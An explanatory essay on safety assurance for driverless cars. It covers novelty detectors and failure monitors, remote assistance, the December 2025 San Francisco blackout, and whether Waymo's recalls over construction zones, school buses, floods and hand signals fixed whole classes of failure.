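A model that sorts the objects in camera images into cars, cyclists and pedestrians has no category for a sofa in the road. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews dozens of ways to detect such an object, most of which build on a few ideas.

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence. The model gives the sofa a score for each category and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent. If the result is 40 per cent car, 35 per cent cyclist and 25 per cent pedestrian, no category stands out, and the detector raises an alarm.

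Distance-based detectors use the network's internal features, a long list of numbers that it computes for each image. Similar images have similar lists, so the training images form clusters. The detector measures how far a new image lies from the nearest cluster, usually allowing for how much each feature normally varies. A difference of ten units is large for a feature that rarely varies by more than one, but normal for a feature that often varies by twenty. A related method trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar images. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large error serves as a warning.

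To detect unfamiliar situations, engineers can train several models on the same task from different random starting points and check whether they agree. The models tend to agree where the training data closely constrains their outputs, and may disagree about an unfamiliar object such as a sofa. Disagreement is harder to interpret when the output is an action instead of a label. If one model steers left round an obstacle and another steers right, both may be correct. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar problem within a single robot model, whose actions can vary greatly from one moment to the next because several would work.

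Finally, a program can check whether the model's output is physically possible, for example by rejecting a pedestrian who appears to move 20 metres in a tenth of a second. In the slides *Resilience Revisited* (2025), the safety researcher Mario Trapp proposes checking a learned person detector against a second program that looks for body parts, and a learned detector of octagonal signs against conventional image processing. Such checks do not depend on the model's estimate of its own confidence, but they catch only outputs that break a rule somebody wrote.

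### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A model whose only categories are car, cyclist and pedestrian has no output for "none of these". The shares it assigns to the three must add up to 100 per cent, even for the sofa, and they may be uneven.

Strange inputs can raise a system's confidence. Suppose a system has only two categories and gives an ordinary image a score of 2 for pedestrian and 1 for cyclist. The usual formula raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives pedestrian 73 per cent. If a strange object has the same features four times as strongly, the scores may become 8 and 4. Pedestrian then gets 98 per cent, although nothing in the training data looked like this object.

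Measuring distance avoids that problem, but Hodge and colleagues point out that a new object may share its texture or shape with a familiar one, so that two things with quite different meanings lie close together in the model's features. An ensemble does not necessarily help, since models that learned from the same data can all make the same mistake. One large image-and-language model in their review identified such objects with over 90 per cent accuracy, but only after researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar categories, which they cannot do for a category nobody has thought of.

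Detectors also raise alarms about novelty that does not matter. In an example that Hodge and colleagues cite, a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings becomes highly uncertain under a black one, even though it could carry on as normal. Conversely, a detector can find nothing unusual in a dangerous scene, as with Koopman's person, pole and stop sign.

### Recent results

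Detectors have improved quickly at finding strange objects in pictures of roads. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector finds 95 per cent of the pixels belonging to strange objects, then measure the percentage of ordinary pixels it wrongly flags. On the RoadAnomaly images, a method from 2023 flagged 17.7 per cent of ordinary pixels and one from 2025 flagged 9.0 per cent. *LARAD* (2026) reports 4.0 per cent on the same images and 2.5 per cent on part of another benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan.

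These scores somewhat overstate how well the detectors perform. According to *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026), the standard benchmarks, including SegmentMeIfYouCan, count only pixels on the road and pavement. A detector could raise an alarm at every tree without lowering its score.

A monitor can instead try to predict when the driving model will be wrong, whether or not the scene is new. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this on two models, one that maps lanes and one that plans a path. They scored each monitor by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

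| What the monitor used | Lane-mapping model | Path-planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the internal features (best version) | 0.73 | – |
| Internal features, after training on past failures | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Only the model's output and, for planning, the car's motion and driving command | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Novelty was the weakest signal for lane mapping. Advani and colleagues found no measurable improvement when they added the internal features to the monitors in the bottom row. An outside assessor may therefore be able to build a useful monitor without access to the internals of a company's model.

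However, none of the monitors comes close to separating good frames from bad ones. The researchers counted a frame as a failure when the lane-mapping model's lanes were on average more than half a metre out of place. When they discarded the 40 per cent of frames that their best monitor rated riskiest, about 23 per cent of the remaining frames were still failures. The monitors had also learned from labelled failures in the same kind of driving, so the scores mostly reflect how well they detect ordinary errors. They could do much worse in an unfamiliar situation.

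In work on robot arms, *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that failure detectors tuned only on familiar conditions can give late warnings, or none, when the appearance of the scene or the wording of the instructions changes. Training on deliberately altered scenes and instructions made the detectors more reliable. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals because each misses failures that the other finds. One works well when a robot makes fast, jerky movements, and the other when it keeps repeating the same failed action. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one attempt in which the warning came before the failure. This was in a small test with a real arm, with 50 attempts and 20 failures, and the only novelty was a black cup instead of a green one, a much smaller change than a sofa on a motorway.

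### Rare surprises and frequent alarms

Even a very good detector of novel scenes raises mostly false alarms when such scenes are rare. In an invented example, one scene in 100,000 is novel, and a detector notices 95 per cent of novel scenes but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary ones. Ten million scenes would contain 100 novel ones, of which the detector would catch 95 and miss 5. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would indicate a novel scene.

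How much false alarms matter depends on what the car does in response. If a scene lasts ten seconds, the car has a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Passengers might not notice if it only eased off the accelerator, but they would not use a taxi that pulled over that often. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it, although they consider missed novelties the more important error in a safety-critical system.

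Engineers could require a second detector to agree before the car does anything drastic. If the two detectors were equally good and erred independently, false alarms would fall from 100,000 to about 1,000, and catches only from 95 to 90. Detectors built from the same data will not err independently, so the real gain would be smaller. Pairing a learned detector with a physical plausibility check looks more promising than pairing two learned detectors.

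The 95 per cent detection rate is the least reliable number in the example. To measure it before release, researchers have to collect novel scenes, and they can collect only what they have thought of or already come across. A detector that finds 95 per cent of the sofas, mattresses and loose animals in a test set may find a much smaller share of the things the test set leaves out. After release, developers can check the rate by looking for incidents in which the car should have raised an alarm and did not, but only once such incidents have happened.

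### What the car does after an alarm

A simpler program can take over when the learned planner may be in a situation it can't handle. Trapp calls this program a "safety player", and its only job is to be the last line of defence. The learned planner, or "counter-player", aims for a quick and comfortable ride. The safety player sends the planner a level of alertness between 0 and 1, so the planner can slow down or leave more room before the safety player has to step in. A graded signal works well when the alarm is unreliable, because a mild response to a weak signal does little harm if the alarm is false.

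Keeping the two jobs apart also lets engineers give the safety checker a tighter limit. In Trapp's example, the braking distance falls from 24.1 metres to 9.6 when the calculation uses the brakes' physical limit instead of a comfortable rate. These figures fit a car at 50 kilometres an hour slowing at 4 and 10 metres per second squared. The higher rate is about the most that good tyres can achieve on dry tarmac. On Koopman's oil patch the car would need much more than 9.6 metres, so a simple checker's assumptions can be wrong too. The checker also depends on the sensors, and will approve a path through anything they miss, such as the dog's leash in Koopman's example.

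If slowing down is not enough, the car is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked off the road. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years, including in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard, because without one a company can count a stop in a live traffic lane as a minimal risk condition. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach safety without a person, while a level 3 car may rely on somebody to take over. Smith suggests that a robotaxi arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in traffic until help arrives, in a way that a human driver would not.

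Stopping is dangerous wherever other people need the space. On a fast road, the next driver may run into the stationary car. Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move on to the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. A car that stops in front of a fire station may block fire engines and endanger people streets away. Pulling over can also be dangerous, and the robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian was doing so at the time. To choose a safe response, the car has to understand a good deal about the scene that has just confused it, so using one response for every surprise seems too simple.

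### Asking a person for help

Waymo described its remote assistance in a February 2026 letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a shared pool of agents, and the next free agent with the right certification answers, on average within seconds. The agents do not watch the cars or drive them. The car keeps driving itself while it waits and can reject the advice. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question before anyone replies. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the fleet size as 3,000 cars.

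*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Markey's office, found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars, so the public doesn't know how much the cars depend on this help. Waymo argues that the number of requests would reveal little, since cars often request help when they could have proceeded without it. That is a fair point, but the company could publish how often an answer changed what a car did.

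Koopman sets out four conditions that remote assistance has to meet.

The car has to detect when it needs help, which is the detection problem again. A model that is confident but wrong sends no request, and assistants who answer questions but don't watch the road cannot make up for that.

**The remote assistant has to understand the scene.** A live view may not be enough, because the important event may already be over. The assistant might need to find out whether a pedestrian on the ground tripped or was struck, whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or whether something is under the wheels. The assistant also joins when the situation is hardest, without having followed what led up to it. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a similar problem.

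**Remote assistants need enough time and the authority to act.** Koopman thinks that understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds or longer. Waymo agrees that remote assistance cannot help avoid a collision, and leaves that to the car. Even when there is plenty of time, company rules may prevent an assistant from moving the vehicle.

**Asking a person for help works only if the person answers correctly.** On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

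The Austin car fully met the first condition. It was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent exactly the right question. Its ability to reject bad advice did not help, because the question was about what the system was uncertain about. The case shows that a system can raise a correct alarm and still take the wrong action. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the case is little evidence that people are better at this than machines.

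All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held in 95 per cent of surprises, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 81 per cent. The third condition can also fail for hundreds of cars at the same time.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. At its peak, the outage affected about 130,000 customers of the utility PG&E (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law expects human drivers to do. They sometimes also ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go.

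The timeline below combines Waymo's January 2026 filing to the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic, and have to move it |
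| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
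| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars |

Three days later, Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. A "concentrated spike" in the cars' requests for confirmation delayed the answers, and the cars waiting for them added to the congestion.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, and that the car eventually drove on by itself after over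 96 per cent of all the stops. Somebody had to go out and retrieve a car about 60 times.

The city had trouble reaching anyone who could move the stuck cars. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stuck Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, in one case for 41 minutes. The SFMTA concedes the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's, and believes busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

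Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile phone connection, but Waymo's later account suggests that the cars received too few answers to their requests for help. The cars had recognised the dark traffic signals, so on that account detection worked, but Koopman's third condition failed for many cars at once.

### Why the help ran out

A simple queue shows how this can happen. Apart from the 3,000 cars and 70 agents, the numbers are invented. Suppose each agent can answer two requests a minute, for a total of 140. On an ordinary evening, each car requests help once every half-hour, which makes 100 requests a minute on average. Because the cars need help for unrelated reasons, their requests rarely bunch together, and nearly every minute brings between 70 and 130, which the agents can easily handle.

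Now the traffic lights go out in an area with 800 of the cars. Each car there reaches a dark signal after every two minutes of driving and asks for confirmation, so without delays the 800 would make 400 requests a minute. The other 2,200 cars still need 73 answers a minute. If those cars get priority, the agents can give the 800 only 67 answers a minute. Each of the 800 then gets an answer about once every 12 minutes, so it drives for two minutes and waits about ten at the next dark signal. At any moment about 670 of the 800 are standing still.

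Waymo would need around 240 agents to prevent this, more than three times as many as it has on duty. Alternatively, the cars could ask for help less often. If they asked at only one dark signal in ten, they would generate 40 requests a minute and there would be almost no queue. In this example, the service runs almost normally until the cars ask at more than about one signal in six, when a queue starts to build. Something like this may be why Waymo's cars coped for hours and then suddenly got into difficulty, although the company has not published the figures that would confirm it.

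The problem gets worse as the fleet grows. With ten times as many cars, an ordinary minute would bring about 1,000 requests, but chance would rarely push that up by more than 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the smaller fleet. A company that staffs for ordinary evenings can therefore run a big fleet with proportionally less spare capacity. But the surge in a blackout grows in proportion to the fleet, so the spare capacity would cover a smaller share of it. In Woods's terms, the company becomes more efficient but loses graceful extensibility.

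The order in which requests for help are answered also matters. Smith observed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Answering a car at the back of a jam achieves nothing until the car at the front has moved, and a system that treats each request separately may answer them in the wrong order.

Human drivers also hesitate at traffic lights that are out, but they differ in how they hesitate, and most get through without asking anyone for help. Cars with identical software lack that variety. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that even if 98 per cent of a fleet of 1,000 cars respond correctly, 20 will still be in trouble, possibly at 20 different junctions during an emergency.

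### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo told the regulator that it had made two technical changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out, so that the cars there have more context and ask less often. The queue example suggests that the second change should be very effective. But it also carries a risk, because the cars will now cross more dark signals without the confirmations that Waymo introduced out of caution. The record of 7,000 crossings is reassuring on that point, but an assistant had approved an unknown share of them.

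At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents. It could not say how many staff it had added, and it would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, although the city had sent two such notices within five minutes during the Grant Avenue fire. According to the SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, Waymo has set up a kind of triage for urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. A California law gave companies until 1 July 2026 to have a line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

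Several critics say the blackout was foreseeable. "This is not an edge case," Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios for *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). "California loses power all the time." Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The city's records support them. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor. So the company knew about dark signals and had reason to know that its hotline could fail in an emergency. It seems not to have anticipated how the two problems would combine when hundreds of cars requested help at once.

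In another disaster, such as an earthquake, the mobile network could fail along with the traffic lights, and then no number of assistants would help. Waymo says that a car that loses its connection can continue safely to a suitable place and pull over. Markey's report notes that this assumes the car can manage without guidance just when it may need it. Hundreds of cars would also be trying to pull over at the same time, on streets that fire engines need.

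An alert for any sudden rise in requests for help, whatever the reason, would be more useful than one for dead signals. A single car's alarm is nearly always false, but when 200 cars in one district ask for help within a few minutes, something has almost certainly happened, even if nobody can yet tell what. The fleet could then detect some surprises that no single car can identify reliably.

San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and exercises to test them. Koopman recommends a full rehearsal in the city, like those American airports must hold every three years, because a rehearsal exposes assumptions that nobody realised they were making. Somebody still has to choose which disaster to rehearse, but some problems, such as a jammed hotline, would show up whether the exercise simulated a flood or an earthquake.

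## Does repairing one failure prevent the next one of its kind?

When a driverless car enters a closed lane, its developer can repair the software. If the repair works for closed lanes in general, each such failure helps engineers remove a whole class of surprises. If it works only for lanes closed in the same way, they have to find and fix each variation separately, and by Koopman's arithmetic they may never find enough of them.

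Much of the disagreement between the views is about whether a repair also prevents similar failures. Supporters of learned systems expect retraining to carry over to similar scenes, as a lesson does for a human driver. Koopman expects most repairs to be narrow. The approach in ISO 21448 depends on repairs carrying over at least partly, because turning an unknown hazard into a known one achieves little if the known one is a single scene.

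The best public evidence is in Waymo's recalls. An American company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For Waymo, which owns its cars, a recall usually means a software update, and the cars can stay in service. The reports describe what went wrong and what the company changed, so readers can follow one hazard through several repairs.

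### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, according to Fox News. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into a construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes all six to cars not recognising the signs at construction zones planned in advance. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including improvements to the cars' awareness of closures.

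On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered the roadworks. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, but did not say which cause applied to which car. In the second case, a car could detect the closure correctly and still cross the cones to avoid something else. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles.

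The June repair was fairly broad. New software recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also got better at identifying planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

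The problem came back in the autumn. Waymo's next recall lists eight events in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited recurring entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, and described three cars entering a closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates the Highway 101 incident to 5 November, so it may be separate from the three events on 9 November, or one of the dates may be wrong.

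The state also cited an incident on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across all the lanes so that no one can pass, usually to clear the road ahead for other workers. A Waymo car tried to get past the highway patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering a traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind the police.

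Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city and filed the recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. It had no final remedy by 30 November and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo replies that the closed-lane events arose in unusual circumstances and that none of those in October and November led to a collision or an injury. A car that enters a closed lane but avoids everyone in it has at least handled part of the surprise. But 11 events are too few to be reassuring. Even if each one independently had a 20 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a one in 12 chance of no collisions.

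### School buses

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars were designed to do this and to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how the two behaviors came into conflict after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. A car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

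The first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus was on 22 September, when the car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed the bus. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

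The cars continued to pass buses. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which summarises a February 2026 report in The Verge, counts at least 24 violations in Austin since the start of the school year, at least four of them after the update. In March, Wired reported that the Austin school district had tried without success to help train the cars to stop for its buses. Briefly's *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses* quotes passages from the Wired article that describe the cars as struggling for months to learn to do so.

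At least one of the later cases had a different cause. In the January incident that the NTSB investigated, the car drove on after a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer, so the November software could have worked perfectly without preventing the incident. An engineer might count the repair as a success and the incident as a new kind of failure. Parents in Austin would reasonably count the incident as the same failure, because a Waymo car had again passed a stopped school bus.

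In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo had finished updating the cars. The repair may still have made incidents less frequent, because there were only eight weeks between the first known case and the end of the update, and there have been roughly 36 school weeks since. If only slightly more than half of the incidents came after the update, the weekly number could have fallen by nearly 80 per cent.

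Waymo's defence makes that reading less likely. The company said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If the incidents had also stopped by then, most of them must have happened in eight weeks of autumn and about 12 school weeks of winter. In that case, the weekly number of incidents fell by at most about a third in the months after the update, and some later change must have solved the problem.

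Citations also don't capture every case. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are probably a small part of the total, because many districts' buses have no cameras to record passing cars.

### Floods and hand signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from operating when and where they were likely to encounter flooded fast roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and in May Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

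Narrowing the operational design domain in this way is sensible, and keeping the cars off freeways is a similar measure, but neither shows whether Waymo can repair the behaviour itself. If the cars rarely meet a flood, a long period without another flooding incident is weak evidence that they would now stop for one.

The recall over hand signals followed a collision at a junction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it announced the recall. It's too early to tell whether the repair will keep working. Hogan lists variations that engineers may still have to handle, such as a person without authority who waves the car through a red light, or a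 diversion that leads onto a freeway the car may not use.

### What was unknown in each case

An engineer listing the dangers of driving in an American city would soon think of roadworks, school buses, floods and police officers, so it is hard to call any of these hazards an unknown unknown. Waymo seems, however, to have missed how its cars would fail when they encountered them.

| Case | What engineers knew about | What they apparently did not foresee |
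|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps | Planned closures with signs | The car would not recognise the signs |
| San Francisco lanes | Lanes closed off with cones | Avoiding another hazard could take priority over the closure |
| School buses | The duty to stay stopped | A new prediction method would trigger an old feature at the wrong time |
| Flooded road | Deep water, which the car detected | The car would slow down but not stop |
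| Hand signals | Officers directing traffic | The car would mishandle losing sight of the officer |
| Traffic break | Police holding back traffic | The car would try to pass them |

The right-hand column is inferred from the repairs, since Waymo would presumably have acted sooner if it had expected these failures. This inference is least certain for the traffic break, because Waymo may have trained its cars on such manoeuvres and found that they still failed. The causes of the October and November closed-lane events are unclear, so those events could be repeats of the May failure or something new.

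A longer list of hazards would therefore have helped little, because engineers needed to look for ways the software could mishandle hazards already on the list. System-Theoretic Process Analysis might have found the school-bus failure, because analysts using it consider when each action would be dangerous, and driving on to clear the way for a bus is an obvious action to check. But the feature had caused no such trouble before August 2025, so an analyst would have had to repeat that step after an update to a different part of the software.

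In both the school-bus and San Francisco failures, the software put a reasonable aim, such as keeping out of a bus's way or avoiding a hazard, ahead of a signal to stay stopped or a barrier to stay behind. Waymo corrected this for school buses in November 2025, and six months later its cars were crossing cones. A human driver might have learned a general lesson about signals and barriers from the earlier mistake. The school-bus repair, as Waymo describes it, changed only how the car weighs getting out of the way against staying stopped for a bus.

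If engineers have to correct the priorities between aims one pair at a time, they could have many corrections to make. Twenty aims make 190 pairs, and the right priority can depend on the situation. For example, a car should cross a line of cones if a police officer directs it to.

The June repair was similarly narrow. It improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. In the November traffic break, police were controlling the road with their cars, and the improvement may not have taken effect if the car did not detect a construction zone.

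### Why the failures came back

One explanation is that Waymo's repairs were too narrow. The changes in April seem to have been aimed mainly at planned closures, and within a month cars were entering roadworks in a different way. Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* describes this as a pattern of hurried repairs. That fits April, when Waymo made operational changes but did not yet announce a recall. It fits June less well, since Waymo kept its cars off freeways for weeks while it looked for the causes, and then changed several parts of the system.

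Another possibility is that learned behaviour is hard to correct even when engineers know what they want. In conventional software they could rewrite the line that sets the wrong priority, but with a learned system they have to retrain the network and check the result. The failed attempt in Austin is some evidence for this, because the district offered help with exactly the situation the cars were getting wrong. But Waymo's reports do not identify which faulty parts were learned, and conventional software can also have badly chosen priorities.

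Greater exposure could explain some of the new events. The November recall covered about a sixth more cars than the June one. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway driving, compared with three a year earlier. Waymo reported 13 construction-zone events in roughly the first six months of public freeway service, and 11 closed-lane events in the four and a half months after the cars returned. That is about 2.1 a month before the repair and 2.4 after it. If the cars met twice as many closures a month after the repair, the risk at each closure fell by roughly 40 per cent. That reduction would be useful, but much smaller than one would expect from a repair that dealt with the whole class of failure.

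However, the cars returned to freeways in late June and the reported events start only on 1 October, a gap that the monthly figures don't show. Eleven events spread at random over the four and a half months after the cars' return would almost never all fall in the last 40 days. Several came on the same day, which makes the gap less surprising, but something probably changed around the end of September. Waymo may have greatly increased its freeway driving, or counted only events from October onwards. It may also have released new software that brought the problem back, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. In that case the June repair could have worked until the new software arrived.

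Another possibility is that closures differ too much for any repair to cover most of them, though this seems unlikely to be the main problem. A contractor may close a ramp with a sign, a lane with cones or a whole road with a parked truck, and may move the cones during the night. But most human drivers stay out of closed lanes without having seen every arrangement of cones, so there must be some general features that a car could learn to respond to. This doesn't establish whether Waymo's cars can learn them from the examples available.

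The record is evidence against the idea that one repair prevents a whole class of unexpected failures. It is weaker evidence that repairs usually fail, because recalls are a biased sample. The public hears mainly about the repairs that failed, which is the reverse of the bias in Wald's bombers. If Waymo changes its software after a near miss with a fallen ladder and its cars then handle ladders well, there may never be a recall. The company's low overall crash rate suggests that many of its repairs work.

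### The counts that would decide it

The most useful figure would be the number of events per closure encountered, before and after each repair. The published counts are compatible with either a small or a large improvement. Suppose the cars met 20,000 closures before June and entered 13 of them, then entered 11 afterwards. The repair cut the risk at each closure by about 15 per cent if they met another 20,000 closures in the later period, but by more than 90 per cent if they met 200,000.

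To tell the explanations apart, an analyst would also need to know which closures resemble the one that prompted the repair.

| Explanation | Entries per closure, for similar closures | Entries per closure, for other closures |
|---|---|---|
| The repair was too narrow | Fall almost to zero | Hardly change |
| The behaviour was hard to correct | Hardly change | Hardly change |
| The repair worked but exposure grew | Fall sharply | Fall sharply, although the total may still rise |
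| A later release undid the repair | Fall, then jump when the release reaches the cars | May jump at the same time |

The numbers would look much the same whether the repairs were too narrow or the closures too varied. To tell which, engineers could set aside a third of their recorded closures, develop a repair using the rest, and then test the new software on the third they set aside. If it still failed on many of those, they could try a broader repair. If several broad repairs also failed, that would be good evidence that the closures were too varied. A simulator would be adequate for much of this, because the scenes come from real roads and the old and new software would face the same ones.

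Analysts should count separate closures as well as cars. On 18 May, the seven cars may all have met the same line of cones, which would make them closer to one failure than to seven. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 separate closures without an entry to show that fewer than one closure in 10,000 leads to one. Passing the same roadworks 30,000 times would show very little about other roadworks.

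The same approach would work for school buses, counting stopped buses instead of closures and separately counting cases in which a remote assistant gave the answer. Waymo should be able to compile most of these figures from its driving logs, although the logs may omit closures that the car failed to recognise. School-bus cameras and road agencies' records of planned works could fill some of those gaps. Outsiders cannot yet do the calculation even for school buses, because the total number of incidents is marked confidential in the regulator's file, according to Bot Mutiny.
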